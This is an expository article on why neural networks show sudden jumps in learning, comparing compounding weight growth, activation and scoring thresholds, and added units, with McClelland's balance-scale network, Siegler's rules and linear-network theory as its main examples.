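# Sudden jumps in what a neural network has learned: gradual weight changes, thresholds and added units

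## What counts as a sudden jump, and the three proposed causes

A neural network is a computer program made of many simple units that pass numbers to one another through adjustable connections. Training changes the strengths of these connections a little at a time, but performance can stay flat for much of a training run and then rise within a short stretch. Psychologists who modelled child development with networks began to argue about the reason in the late 1980s, and researchers who train language models argue about it now.

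Gopalani, Lubana and Hu (2024) recorded a clear example of a sudden jump in *Abrupt Learning in Transformers*. They trained a small transformer (the kind of network that underlies language models) to fill in missing numbers in seven-by-seven grids. About 30% of the entries in each grid were blank, but they could be estimated from the rest because the rows and columns followed a simple mathematical relation. Training ran for 50,000 steps, with 256 new grids at each step. The error stayed roughly level until about step 15,000 and then dropped sharply. The average squared error on the blank entries was about 0.224 at step 4,000 and 0.013 at the end.

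The training procedure did not change at step 15,000. The step size stayed at 0.0001 throughout, and with this training method, typically no connection strength moves by more than about 0.0001 in one step.

On the plateau, the network copied the visible entries almost perfectly and put a number very close to zero in every blank. Given how Gopalani and colleagues generated the grids, filling the blanks with zeros should give an average squared error of 2/9, or about 0.222. The error they measured was very close to this. So the plateau began only after the network had learned the easy part of the task. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, found a similar pattern in a network that adds neighbouring numbers in a sequence. That network soon got the first number right, which only requires copying, while most of its other answers stayed wrong.

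### Units, weights and gradient descent

Each unit holds a number, its activation. Input units carry the problem, output units carry the answer, and hidden units lie between them. The strength of a connection is its weight. To find a unit's activation, the program multiplies each incoming activation by the weight on its connection, adds up the products, and adds a constant belonging to that unit, the bias. An activation function then turns this sum, the net input, into the unit's output. Most of the older models used the S-shaped logistic function:

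$$a = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\text{net}}}$$

When a logistic unit's net input goes from 0 to 1, its output rises from 0.50 to 0.73. When the net input goes from 4 to 5, the output rises only from 0.982 to 0.993. The same change in input can therefore have a large effect or almost none, depending on the net input the unit starts from.

Through training, hidden units can come to represent something the input does not state directly, such as which of two quantities is larger when the input gives only the quantities. Training reduces the loss, a continuous measure of how far the outputs are from the correct ones. In the grid example, the loss was the squared error averaged over all 49 entries.

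The usual training method is gradient descent. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each weight, and each slope is the rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. One step of training moves every weight a short way downhill:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here θ stands for all the weights together, t for the step, L for the loss, and η for the learning rate, a small number the experimenter picks. Farid (2026) points out in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* that a single step changes the weights by an amount proportional to η, so the function the network computes also changes only by an amount of that order. McClelland and Jenkins (1991), in *Nature, Nurture, and Connections*, describe the learning rule as adjusting each weight in proportion to how much its adjustment can reduce the error. A weight that currently has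 little effect on the error will therefore barely change, even if the finished network will depend on it.

### What "sudden" can mean

A steep change can still be continuous. Performance then passes through all the values between low and high, only quickly, and anyone who saved the weights often enough would find the intermediate states. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, proved that a long plateau and a fast finish can arise in this way with no randomness and no discrete steps. Their task was parity. The input is a string of digits, each +1 or −1, and the correct answer is the product of k of them; the network has to find out which k. For the proof they took a simplified network that multiplies k weighted sums, each computed from its own block of n′ digits, and they let the learning rate shrink to zero, so that the weights glide instead of stepping.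 Pure guessing gives an error of 50%. For k of at least 3, with T(ε) as the time at which the error first falls to ε,

$$\frac{T(0.49)}{T(0)} \ge 1 - O\left((n')^{1-k/2}\right)$$

When k = 4, the fraction of training during which error falls from 49% to zero shrinks at least as fast as 1/n′, so for long inputs the network performs near chance for almost all of training.

The theorem covers one idealised network, but it shows that gradual weight changes do not guarantee a gradual learning curve. It does not imply that every network plateaus. Barak and colleagues also trained more ordinary networks on parity, and nearly all showed the plateau, but two wide ones with polynomial activation functions improved steadily from the start.

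A true discontinuity skips the intermediate values, however closely one looks. The plainest cases come from a response rule, which turns graded outputs into a discrete answer. In 1989, James McClelland built a network to imitate children's judgements of a balance scale. As McClelland and Jenkins describe it, one output unit stood for "left side down" and another for "right side down". If one output exceeded the other by 0.333, that side was the answer, and any smaller gap counted as "balance". When the gap grows from 0.332 to 0.334, the answer changes from "balance" to one side with no answer in between, although the outputs have hardly changed.

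Anyone claiming a discontinuity has to say which quantity jumped: the weights, the outputs, a single answer or an average score. Psychologists who test for discontinuity in children borrow a definition from catastrophe theory, a branch of mathematics. *A connectionist model of a continuous developmental transition* (Schapiro and McClelland, 2009) defines a discontinuity in this sense as a sudden change in one variable that results from small continuous changes in others. By that definition, showing that the weights changed smoothly does not settle whether there was a discontinuity, because smooth changes can cause one.

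Steep and discontinuous changes are also hard to tell apart in practice. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, followed Pythia, a family of language models with published checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from many points in training. When the models had to continue a repeated sequence, the probability of the correct next item stayed very small and then jumped from one checkpoint to the next. But for most of the run, neighbouring checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so a steep but continuous rise between two of them would look the same as a discontinuity.

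Steep rises and discontinuities both concern one network over time, but much of the recent argument concerns differences between finished models of different sizes. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, a definition that *Position* (2025) quotes. An ability can meet this definition even if the large model acquired it slowly during training.

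Baherwani and colleagues looked for jumps across both training time and model size. They compared five sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten training runs at each size that differed in their random starting weights. At the two largest sizes, all ten runs learned the repetition task. At smaller sizes, some runs learned it and others never did. The moment of learning varied from run to run, but larger models learned the task earlier on average. Individual runs showed a jump, but there was no sharp line between sizes that can do the task and sizes that cannot.

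A plot with one run per size can easily show a sharp threshold even when the chance of learning a skill rises gradually with size. Suppose that chance is 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% at four increasing sizes. If we train one model at each size, about a third of the time the two small ones will fail and the two large ones will succeed, which looks like a threshold. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) argues that many reported breakthroughs may have this explanation, with the probability of learning the skill changing continuously with size while the plotted score jumps.

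### The proposed causes

Researchers have offered three explanations for a jump in a network that changes by small steps.

One proposed cause is that slow weight changes compound. How fast a weight changes depends on the values of the other weights along the same path, so learning is slow while they are all small and speeds up as they grow. *Rethinking Innateness*, a 1996 book by Jeffrey Elman and colleagues on development and neural networks, states the general principle that the relation between mechanism and behaviour is often nonlinear, and small changes can have dramatic effects.

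Another explanation is that a threshold causes the jump. An S-shaped or step-like activation function can turn a smooth change in a unit's input into an abrupt change in its output. A pass mark can have the same effect on a score, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes how a benchmark that records only success or failure makes a steadily improving model appear to improve suddenly.

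The remaining explanation is that the network has to gain new units. On this view, a jump comes when the network adds a hidden unit that makes a better solution available, and a fixed network, whose units and connections are all present from the start, is the wrong model of abrupt progress. The standard example is cascade-correlation, a training method that adds hidden units one at a time. Munakata and McClelland (2003) defend gradual change, but in *Connectionist models of development* they count such networks as a legitimate variant within the same general framework.

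The causes can act together. A network might add a hidden unit, the weights around that unit might grow slowly at first and faster later, and the score might change only when an output crosses a pass mark. All three would then contribute to a single jump in the score. The disagreement is over which of them a jump requires. If a network with a fixed number of units produces the jump, new units are not necessary for it. The pass mark cannot be the only cause if the jump still appears with a continuous score.

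### The balance-scale task

Much of the older debate was about one experiment with children, which Bärbel Inhelder and Jean Piaget introduced in 1958. The child looks at a beam on a central support, with evenly spaced pegs on either side and blocks on some of them. The experimenter locks the beam in place and asks whether it would tip left, tip right or balance if released. In this task, "weight" means the load on the beam. The correct method is to multiply the number of blocks on each side by their distance from the centre. The side with the larger product, or torque, goes down.

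The psychologist Robert Siegler turned this into a diagnostic test with 24 problems, four of each of six types. He proposed that children answer by one of four rules. Under Rule I a child compares only the number of blocks. Under Rule II the child also compares distances, but only when the numbers are equal. Under Rule III the child always considers both number and distance, and wavers when they favor different sides. For scoring, Siegler treated this wavering as a random guess among the three answers. Under Rule IV the child compares torques. The examples below show the answers each rule gives.

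| Problem type | Left side | Right side | Outcome | Rule I | Rule II | Rule III | Rule IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | 3 blocks, peg 2 | 3 blocks, peg 2 | balance | right | right | right | right |
| Weight | 4 blocks, peg 3 | 2 blocks, peg 3 | left down | right | right | right | right |
| Distance | 3 blocks, peg 4 | 3 blocks, peg 2 | left down | wrong | right | right | right |
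| Conflict-weight | 4 blocks, peg 2 | 2 blocks, peg 3 | left down | right | right | 1 in 3 | right |
| Conflict-distance | 2 blocks, peg 4 | 3 blocks, peg 2 | left down | wrong | wrong | 1 in 3 | right |
| Conflict-balance | 2 blocks, peg 4 | 4 blocks, peg 2 | balance | wrong | wrong | 1 in 3 | right |
| Expected score out of 24 | | | | 12 | 16 | 16 | 24 |

Rules II and III give the same expected total, so a count of correct answers cannot distinguish them. Siegler used the pattern of answers instead, and credited a child with a rule when fewer than four of the 24 answers departed from it. The table also shows that moving from Rule I to Rule II changes only the answers to distance problems, which is why later tests for discontinuity concentrate on that step.

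About 90% of the children fitted one of the four rules, according to McClelland and Jenkins. Children up to about six or seven typically followed Rule I, and college students typically followed Rule III or IV, though many could not state the torque principle. Two findings fit less well with the idea that the whole mind moves up a stage at once. Children who followed Rule II often followed a different rule on a retest. And when Siegler gave children other tasks that required combining two quantities, the same child could follow Rule III on one and Rule I on another.

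Another weakness is that Siegler tested groups of children of different ages, and a gap between age groups does not show that any one child changed abruptly. Comparing models of different sizes has a similar problem.

Even so, the orderly sequence challenged anyone who modelled the mind as a network. If children hold explicit rules, stage-like progress needs little explanation, because a child either has the rule about distance or does not. A typical network stores no such rules and changes its weights in small steps, so one might expect its answers to drift. To match the children, it would have to keep to one rule-like pattern for a long stretch of training, move fairly quickly to the next, and go through the patterns in the right order. Schapiro and McClelland also point out that the two accounts make different predictions about a child in transition. On a strict rule-based account, the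 child is either sensitive to distance or not, whereas in a network that changes continuously, sensitivity should come in degrees, with large differences in distance affecting the answer before small ones do.

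## The case that gradual weight changes are enough

McClelland's balance-scale network kept the same units throughout training. Yet it answered for a while like a child who ignores distance, and then, within a few rounds of training, like one who takes distance into account. McClelland and Jenkins argue that weight growth alone explains this change, because growth in one weight speeds up growth in others. Later work found the same effect in networks simple enough to solve exactly, so researchers can now say under what conditions such growth produces a jump and how long the jump takes to begin.

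### McClelland's network

The network has 20 input units, four hidden units and two output units. Ten of the inputs encode load, the number of blocks (one to five) on each side of the beam. The other ten encode distance, which is given by the peg the blocks sit on. Every possible value has its own unit, so each problem switches on four inputs, one for the load and one for the distance on each side. This encoding doesn't represent four blocks as more than three, so the network has to learn the order.

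Two of the hidden units receive connections only from the load inputs, and two only from the distance inputs. All four connect to both outputs. The network therefore has 48 weights and six biases. The training target was 1 for the side that goes down and 0 for the other, or 0.5 for both if the beam balances.

Five loads and five distances on each side give 625 possible problems. McClelland included every problem with equal distances five times in one version of the training set and ten times in another, and all other problems once. The loads therefore differed in 80% of the training problems in both versions, but the distances differed in only 44% in the first and 29% in the second. This imbalance reflects an assumption that children have more experience with load than with distance as what determines which side is heavier.

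The weights started at random values between −0.5 and 0.5. In each epoch, or round of training, the program drew 100 problems at random, added up the corrections for all of them, and changed the weights once. It then ran a 24-problem test like Siegler's. McClelland did two runs with each training set.

For about the first ten epochs, both outputs stayed near 0.5 on every problem, which counts as always answering "balance". After a short transition, the network's answers fitted Rule I for a longer period, then became inconsistent again. Distance then began to decide the answers when the loads were equal, and soon it affected the conflict problems too. From then on, the answers mostly fitted Rule III and occasionally Rule IV. Excluding the opening period, 85% of the tests fitted one of Siegler's four rules, compared with about 90% of children. The remaining tests showed a bias toward one side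 of the beam, fell on the border between Rules I and II, or both. Siegler had also seen some borderline children, but the side bias is not typical of children.

### Why the growth speeds up

If a hidden unit's connections to the outputs are weak, a change in its activation hardly affects the outputs, so training barely corrects the connection from a distance input to that unit.

The output connections learn slowly at first for a different reason. While the input connections are weak and random, the hidden unit's activation has little to do with the right answer, so corrections from different training problems push its output connections in different directions and mostly cancel. Each layer learns slowly until the other has learned something. But both keep changing slightly, and every small gain in one layer enlarges the corrections in the other.

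McClelland and Jenkins looked at the weights in one of the runs with tenfold repetition. At epoch 20, early in the Rule I phase, one hidden unit responded most to a heavier left side and another to a heavier right side, while the distance weights had barely moved from their random starting values. Over the next 20 epochs the distance weights began to organise, but the network's answers still followed Rule I. At epoch 40 these weights were still slightly too weak to push the outputs out of the range that counts as "balance". The network moved to Rule II and then Rule III within several epochs.

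The response rule contributes to that last step, since it turns a small difference between the outputs into a different answer. It cannot explain all of the abruptness, because the weights also followed an S-shaped course. McClelland and Jenkins plotted the gap between the most positive and most negative connections for one load unit and one distance unit. The gap stayed small at first, widened fairly quickly, and then levelled off.

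### Readiness to learn

If distance weights can grow while the answers stay the same, two networks that give identical answers may differ in what they can learn next. Siegler found such a difference in children in 1976. He showed the outcomes of either distance problems or conflict problems to five-year-olds and eight-year-olds who all followed Rule I. After distance problems, children of both ages usually moved to Rule II. After conflict problems, the eight-year-olds usually moved to Rule II or III, but the five-year-olds stayed at Rule I or became inconsistent.

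McClelland and Jenkins gave conflict problems to the network at two points in its Rule I phase, epochs 20 and 40. The epoch-40 network reached Rule II after a single pass through the problems, but the epoch-20 network gradually returned to random answers. Its hidden units held no usable information about distance, so the problems gave it contradictory evidence about load, because sometimes the heavier side went down and sometimes the lighter one did.

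In separate simulations with a similar network, Jenkins imitated Siegler's experiments more closely. Jenkins first trained only the load side until the network followed Rule I perfectly. Forty epochs of mostly distance problems then moved it to Rule II, but forty epochs of mostly conflict problems left it at Rule I.

Next, Jenkins went back to the Rule I network and trained its distance units to indicate which side had the greater distance. This training used two extra output units and did not change the connections to the balance-scale outputs. The network's answers to balance problems stayed the same, but the conflict training that had failed before now worked. Scores on conflict-weight problems fell from 100% to 75%, and scores on conflict-distance and conflict-balance problems rose from 0% to 50%, which is close to Rule III.

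The second simulation is more informative because Jenkins changed only the distance side, without changing any answers, and that change determined whether later training had any effect. Siegler found something similar in children. When he asked young Rule I children to reproduce a beam, they usually got the number of blocks right and the pegs wrong. Once he had trained them to represent distance correctly, they too could learn from conflict problems. The simulations came after the children's results, though, so they explain known findings rather than predict new ones. Jenkins also built the "young" state by hand, while McClelland's network passed through it in ordinary training.

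Evidence that children's own sensitivity to distance grows gradually is weaker. McClelland and Jenkins cite an experiment by Wilkening and Anderson in which people aged nine to 20 adjusted the load on one side until they thought the beam would balance. Older groups took more account of distance. But a group average can rise smoothly either because each person gradually becomes more sensitive or because more people have switched from ignoring distance to using it. McClelland and Jenkins concede that the data do not distinguish between these explanations.

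### The smallest network with a plateau

The balance-scale network has S-shaped units and a response rule, so it cannot show that growing weights would be enough without them. A network with two weights can. It has one input x, one hidden unit and one output, and each unit simply passes on its summed input. With weights a and b, the output is abx. Suppose that the correct output is sx, where s is the target strength, and that x² averages 1. Half the average squared error is then

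$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(s - ab)^2$$

and gradient descent with very small steps changes the weights at the rates

$$\frac{da}{dt} = b\,(s - ab), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = a\,(s - ab)$$

One unit of time is 1/η training steps, where η is the learning rate. Each weight changes at a rate proportional to the remaining error, s − ab, times the other weight, so a grows slowly while b is small, and vice versa.

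Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved these equations. By the product rule, the product u = ab changes at the rate (a² + b²)(s − u). If a and b start equal they stay equal, so a² + b² is 2u, and

$$\frac{du}{dt} = 2u\,(s - u)$$

The time that u takes to go from u₀ to u₁ is

$$t = \frac{1}{2s}\,\ln\frac{u_1\,(s - u_0)}{u_0\,(s - u_1)}$$

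When s = 1, u reaches half strength at t = 3.45 if it starts at 0.001, and at t = 6.91 if it starts at 0.000001. Smaller starting weights delay the rise without slowing it, since going from 10% to 90% of full strength takes 2.20 in both cases.

Learning continues during the wait. At first u doubles about every 0.35 units of time. Starting from one millionth, it reaches about 0.001 after ten doublings, when the loss has fallen by only 0.2%. It reaches half strength after another stretch of the same length.

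With a single weight between input and output, u is the weight itself and

$$\frac{du}{dt} = s - u$$

With one weight, learning is fastest at the start and slows as the error shrinks, so there is no plateau. The network passes 10% at about t = 0.1 and takes another 2.20 to reach 90%, exactly as long as the network with two weights. For s = 1, then, the second weight delays the rise but does not make it faster.

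Both networks can represent the same functions, because one weight can take any value that the product ab can. The plateau is therefore not caused by a shortage of capacity. A threshold does not explain it either, because every unit is linear and the loss is continuous. A network can improve slowly for a long time and then quickly even if all its units are linear.

The two-weight curve may be too gradual to call a jump. When u starts at 0.000001, it takes 5.81 units of time to reach 10%, and the rise that follows lasts more than a third as long. Small enough starting weights can make the wait any number of times longer than the rise, but the wait grows only logarithmically as the weights shrink. For the rise to take a tenth as long as the wait, each weight would have to start at about one ten-billionth.

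Longer chains produce much sharper jumps. For D weights in a row that all start equal, the general equation of Saxe and colleagues is

$$\frac{du}{dt} = D\,u^{\,2 - 2/D}\,(s - u)$$

Solving it with s = 1 and every weight starting at 0.01 gives these times:

| Weights in the chain | Time to reach 10% | Time from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 2.20 |
| 2 | 3.51 | 2.20 |
| 3 | 98 | 2.01 |
| 4 | 4,999 | 1.80 |

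The rise takes about 2% as long as the wait with three weights, and less than 0.04% as long with four. Near the start, each weight's rate of change contains the product of all the others, and a product of three small numbers is far smaller than any one of them.

If all the weights are zero, every rate is zero and training never begins, although raising a and b together would lower the loss. This setting is a saddle point, and the plateau is the time the weights spend near it. A plateau occurs only if the weights start near the saddle point. If a starts at 1 and b at 0, for example, b immediately grows at the full rate s.

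Experimenters can test this explanation by changing the starting weights, keeping the same units, and seeing whether the delay changes. Saxe and colleagues trained linear networks with three to 100 layers on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. Deeper networks took longer to learn when the weights started at conventionally scaled random values, but learning time did not increase with depth when each layer started as a random orthogonal matrix, which passes signals on without stretching or shrinking them.

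### Several features in turn

The two-weight network learns only one thing, in one jump. Siegler's children went through several stages, and a network with many inputs and outputs can do the same. *Exact solutions* shows how this happens in a linear network with one hidden layer. It uses the singular value decomposition, a standard tool of linear algebra, to split the correlations between inputs and outputs into separate patterns, each with its own strength s. If the inputs are uncorrelated and the patterns do not interfere at the start, each pattern follows its own copy of the equation for u.

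*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) illustrates the patterns with four items (a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose) and properties such as moving, flying and having petals. Apart from what all four items have in common, the strongest pattern separates the animals from the plants. Weaker patterns separate the canary from the salmon and the oak from the rose.

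The network learns strong patterns first, because the time needed to learn a pattern is roughly proportional to 1/s. If one pattern has strength 2 and another has strength 1, and both start at 0.000001, the first reaches 90% of its full strength at t = 4.18, while the second does not reach 10% until t = 5.81. Between those times, the network has learned one distinction but hardly any of the other, and it barely improves. In a network without a hidden layer, all patterns develop on the same timescale, so there are no such stages.

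Saxe and colleagues' formula assumes that patterns do not interfere at the start, which is convenient but unrealistic, so they compared it with simulations. The task had 32 items with 1,000 features each, generated from a branching tree of categories. Linear networks that started from small random weights followed the predicted curves fairly closely. So did networks with an S-shaped activation function (tanh), although the researchers warn that this agreement probably depends on the task.

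For data with such a tree structure, Saxe and colleagues derived in 2018 that broader distinctions have larger strengths, so a network with a hidden layer learns them before the finer ones. Psychologists report a similar order in young children. The theory also predicts a temporary mistake. After the network has learned to separate animals from plants, but before it can separate birds from fish, its prediction that a salmon can fly goes up. It comes down again only when the finer distinction develops. Saxe and colleagues compare this to children who believe that worms have bones, which nobody has taught them. They also prove that a network without a hidden layer never makes such errors, so depth changes more than the speed of learning. The resemblance to children is only qualitative, since the theory does not fit any child's learning curve.

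Extra layers don't let a linear network represent anything more, so it will do badly on most real problems. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) uses linear networks as a model simple enough to analyze how depth itself affects learning. *Exact solutions* notes that every stationary point in these networks other than the best solution is a saddle point, so some direction always reduces the error further.

### The length of the first plateau in non-linear networks

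Practical networks are non-linear, which can change how training leaves a saddle point. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, studied networks whose hidden units use the ReLU, one of the most common activation functions. A ReLU unit outputs its net input if that is positive and zero otherwise.

Bantzis and colleagues describe the first plateau in two phases. The weights begin close to zero. At first, mostly their proportions change and their overall size hardly does, until they point in a direction along which the loss falls. Then they grow quickly in that direction, and the loss drops. If the solution is still too simple to fit the data, training slows down near another saddle point, and the process can repeat. Researchers call this pattern saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

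The escape time depends on depth in the same way as in the chain of linear weights. With two layers, the weights grow exponentially once their direction has settled. With L > 2 layers, the escape time is proportional to the starting size raised to the power −(L − 2). ReLU networks differ in what they learn first. During the first escape, every layer of a deep linear network carries a single pattern, whereas the earliest layers of a ReLU network can carry several, and the later a layer is, the closer it comes to carrying only one. The proofs by Bantzis and colleagues cover only the first escape. They conjecture that deep ReLU networks go on to visit a sequence of saddle points, and earlier experiments did find several plateaus in such networks.

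Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, treat smooth activation functions instead. They let the first r layers start at a small size ε and the other layers at ordinary size. The time to leave the first saddle point is then proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\Gamma} \times \begin{cases} 1 & r = 1 \\ \ln(1/\varepsilon) & r = 2 \\ \varepsilon^{-(r-2)} & r \ge 3 \end{cases}$$

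Here Γ measures how strongly the correct output correlates with the inputs. It is the length of the vector obtained by multiplying each input by the correct output and averaging over the data. The total number of layers, their width and the activation function change the length of the plateau only by a constant factor. A ten-layer network with two small layers therefore has a fairly short plateau. If ε falls from 0.01 to 0.001, the plateau becomes 1.5 times as long with two small layers, ten times as long with three, and a hundred times as long with four.

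The formula matched simulations with one to six small layers. For each r, Rawal and DeWeese set the constant factor from a single starting size and predicted the escape times for the other sizes. The agreement was similar when they trained on images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and when they trained in discrete steps on small random batches of data.

They also varied what the network had to learn by combining several features whose correlations with the input could partly cancel. Predictions based on Γ, which accounts for this cancellation, were off by about 0.8% on average, compared with about 49% for predictions that just added up the strengths of the separate features. Because of cancellation, a network can stay on a long plateau even when each feature would have been quick to learn alone.

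So non-linearity does not remove the plateaus that compounding weights cause. But the theory leaves much abrupt learning unexplained. It covers only the first escape from a plateau. It also assumes a single output, in which case all the features begin to emerge together, so it does not produce a series of stages like Siegler's. And it requires that a unit with zero net input give zero output. McClelland's logistic units give 0.5, so the theorem does not apply to the balance-scale network.

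The correlation Γ must also be above zero. When two or more digits matter in parity, no single digit is correlated with the answer, so Γ is zero and the formula gives no time. Compounding can still occur in parity. The simplified network that Barak and colleagues analysed multiplies k weighted sums, so the correction to each sum's weights contains the other k − 1 sums. If we treat this network as a chain of k weights that each start at 1/√n′, the wait grows as n′ to the power k/2 − 1, which matches the exponent in their theorem.

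### What the balance-scale network depends on

The theory helps explain why McClelland's network needed its lopsided training set. Repeating the problems with equal distances makes load the stronger predictor, and the network learns stronger patterns first. If both cues were equally strong, the network would learn them at the same speed, as McClelland and Jenkins acknowledge, and would not go through a long period of relying on load alone. The order of the stages therefore comes from an assumption about children's experience. McClelland and Jenkins suggest that other differences might produce the same order, for example if load is more noticeable, or if children already know how to order loads before they start thinking about balance.

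The separate hidden units for load and distance also matter. McClelland and Jenkins report that the stages become much less clear if the hidden units mix the two cues from the start. Linear networks can learn patterns one after another even when the patterns share hidden units, but the theory for them assumes very small starting weights. McClelland's ranged up to 0.5, which may be partly why his network needed the separation. Critics could also object that the two distance units were nearly dormant during early training and that McClelland had put them in place beforehand.

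Other weaknesses have less to do with gradual learning. Because each number of blocks has its own input unit, the network cannot extend what it has learned to numbers that never came up in training. McClelland and Jenkins think a better input code would probably fix this. The network is also too accurate on conflict-balance problems in its Rule III phase.

McClelland and Jenkins do not expect it to fix the network's failure to master Rule IV. The network met Siegler's criterion for that rule on some tests, but the criterion tolerates a few errors, and the network kept making mistakes on conflict problems. People who score as Rule IV do not follow the torque rule perfectly either, but the network's errors were more pronounced, and some people clearly do master the rule. McClelland and Jenkins suspect that strict use of Rule IV takes deliberate arithmetic, and their network models only what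 people learn without being able to put it into words.

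## The case that thresholds in units and in scoring make the jump

McClelland's balance-scale network has thresholds in two places. Its units have an S-shaped activation function, and a response rule turns its outputs into one of three answers. Both can make a smooth change abrupt. The activation function affects what the network computes, but the response rule affects only what the experimenter records, so the experimenter can remove that threshold by scoring the same outputs another way.

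### Steep units

How abruptly a logistic unit responds depends on its gain, a constant g that multiplies the net input:

$$a = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g\,\text{net}}}$$

The output is 10% when g × net is −2.2 and 90% when it is 2.2. Suppose the net input climbs steadily from −3 to 3, by 0.01 in each epoch. At three different gains, the output behaves as follows:

| Gain | Output at net input −0.5 | Output at net input 0.5 | Epochs from 10% to 90% |
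|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.378 | 0.622 | 439 |
| 10 | 0.007 | 0.993 | 44 |
| 100 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 4 |

With a gain of 100, the output stays below 10% for almost 300 epochs and then passes 90% about four epochs later, although the net input never speeds up.

Bates and Elman (2002), in *Connectionism and the Study of Change*, name three features that make networks nonlinear: threshold functions, the layers between input and output, and the learning rule. They argue that this nonlinearity lets networks show sudden moments of "insight". *Rethinking Innateness*, which the two wrote with four colleagues, applies the idea to development in general. When a child's behaviour changes dramatically, psychologists tend to infer an equally dramatic cause just beforehand, such as the learning of a rule. The book's best-known counterexample is the English past tense. Networks that learn it change their behaviour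 in ways that psychologists once attributed to a switch from memorising verbs to applying a rule, but a single mechanism that works in small steps produces all of these changes.

Matthew Rispoli (1999), in a review essay on the book, thought the chapter on the shape of change was its best because it shows mathematically how one continuous equation can produce apparent stages. He concluded that anyone who claims a stage now has to show that a nonlinear continuous model does not fit the data. Valian (1999), in *Rethinking learning*, was more critical and called these models stipulative. This criticism has some merit, since an equation can reproduce a learning curve without identifying its cause.

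The linear network with two weights is a good illustration. If its target strength is 1 and its weights start equal, the product of the weights follows

$$u(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2(t - t_0)}}$$

where t₀ is the time at which it reaches one half. This is the logistic function again, with time in place of the net input. A single logistic unit with a gain of 2 produces exactly the same curve if its net input rises by 1 per unit of time. In the linear network the weights compound and there is no threshold. In the logistic unit the net input rises steadily and the activation function does all the bending. No measurement of the output alone could tell them apart.

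The two causes are also hard to separate inside one network. A unit with a gain of 10 computes the same thing as a unit with a gain of 1 whose incoming weights and bias are ten times as large. Under plain gradient descent, raising a unit's gain from 1 to 10 has the same effect as starting its incoming weights and bias at ten times the size and multiplying their learning rate by 100. Because larger weights act like a higher gain, a unit that starts with small weights responds almost linearly and becomes steeper as training enlarges them, which is often how a sharp threshold arises in networks of this kind.

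A steep unit also learns poorly when its net input is far from the threshold. Gradient descent multiplies each correction to the unit's incoming weights by the slope of the activation function, g·a(1 − a). At a net input of −3, this slope is about 0.045 with a gain of 1 and about one trillionth with a gain of 10. The steady climb in the table is therefore artificial. If a unit with a gain of 10 started at −3, its own learning would hardly move it, and something else, such as a change in the units that feed it, would have to push it towards the threshold.

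If thresholds cause the jump, a network with some noise should answer inconsistently around the transition and more steadily before and after it, as children often do. Munakata and McClelland suggest adding random noise to each unit's net input, because human thinking is intrinsically variable. This noise matters most when the network is near the boundary between two responses. In a unit with a gain of 10, for example, noise of ±0.2 moves the output between 0.12 and 0.88 if the net input is 0, but leaves it above 0.999 if the net input is 1.

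### Jumps when the weights change at a constant rate

*Sudden restructuring of memory representations in recurrent neural networks* (Howlett, 2025) isolates the effect of thresholds by using an Amari-Hopfield network, in which weight changes do not compound. This is a simple model of memory in which every unit connects to every other and each unit is either +1 or −1. To recall a pattern, the network starts in some state and repeatedly updates all its units at once until the state stops changing. At each update, a unit becomes +1 if its summed input is zero or more, and −1 otherwise. The state where the network settles is called an attractor, and the starting states that lead to it form its basin. The larger a memory's basin, the greater the number of garbled versions from which the network can restore the pattern.

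The network used a Hebbian learning rule, which raises the weight between two units by 1 if they are in the same state in the pattern and lowers it by 1 if they differ. Each presentation of a pattern therefore changes every weight by 1. The hundredth presentation has the same effect on the weights as the first, so growth in one weight cannot speed up growth in another.

Howlett's main network had ten units and therefore 1,024 possible states, few enough to test them all. Howlett first stored 50 random patterns in it, each multiplied by 10. Because the learning rule multiplies the states of two units together, each of these patterns had the same effect as 100 ordinary presentations. Howlett then presented a new random pattern, the target, up to 1,000 times, and after each presentation counted the starting states that led to it. Howlett ran this procedure 100 times, with new patterns each time.

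Only 1.26% of the presentations, or about 13 in a run of 1,000, enlarged the target's basin. A lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of large values, best fitted the sizes of the increases. The median increase on the fitted curve is about 13 states, but the average increase was about 38 because a few were far larger.

For any given state, the summed input to a unit changes by the same amount with every presentation, so it can cross zero only once. When it does, the unit flips and the state leads to a different state. If that new path ends at the target, the state joins the target's basin, along with any states that led to it. Howlett found that new states often joined in branches of this kind, although 69% of the branches consisted of a single state.

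A count of states can only change by whole numbers, so some unevenness was inevitable. The long waits and the size of the largest increases are more informative. Howlett also found abrupt increases in networks of 100 and 1,000 units, using a sample of starting states at set distances from the target. When he averaged the 100 runs of the small network, the jumps blurred into a fairly smooth curve. He points out that group averages can hide steps in people's learning in the same way.

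So thresholds in units can produce jumps without the weights changing any faster. But this network has no hidden units, its units have no intermediate values, and its learning rule does not reduce an error. Most networks trained by gradient descent have graded units, so a small weight change moves the output of any one unit only slightly. The result does not show how often unit thresholds cause jumps in other networks.

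### Response rules and exact match

McClelland's response rule, with its cutoff of 0.333, hid part of what his network had learned. Suppose both outputs start at 0.5 on a distance problem and learning raises one net input and lowers the other by equal amounts. The gap between the outputs reaches 0.333 only when each net input has moved by 0.69. Until then the answer is "balance", as it would be if the network did not use distance. With a cutoff of 0.1, the answer would have changed when each net input had moved by 0.20, so the Rule I phase would have ended earlier in training.

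McClelland needed some cutoff because children say which side will go down rather than report a number between 0 and 1. But with the network, anyone can look at the gap directly.

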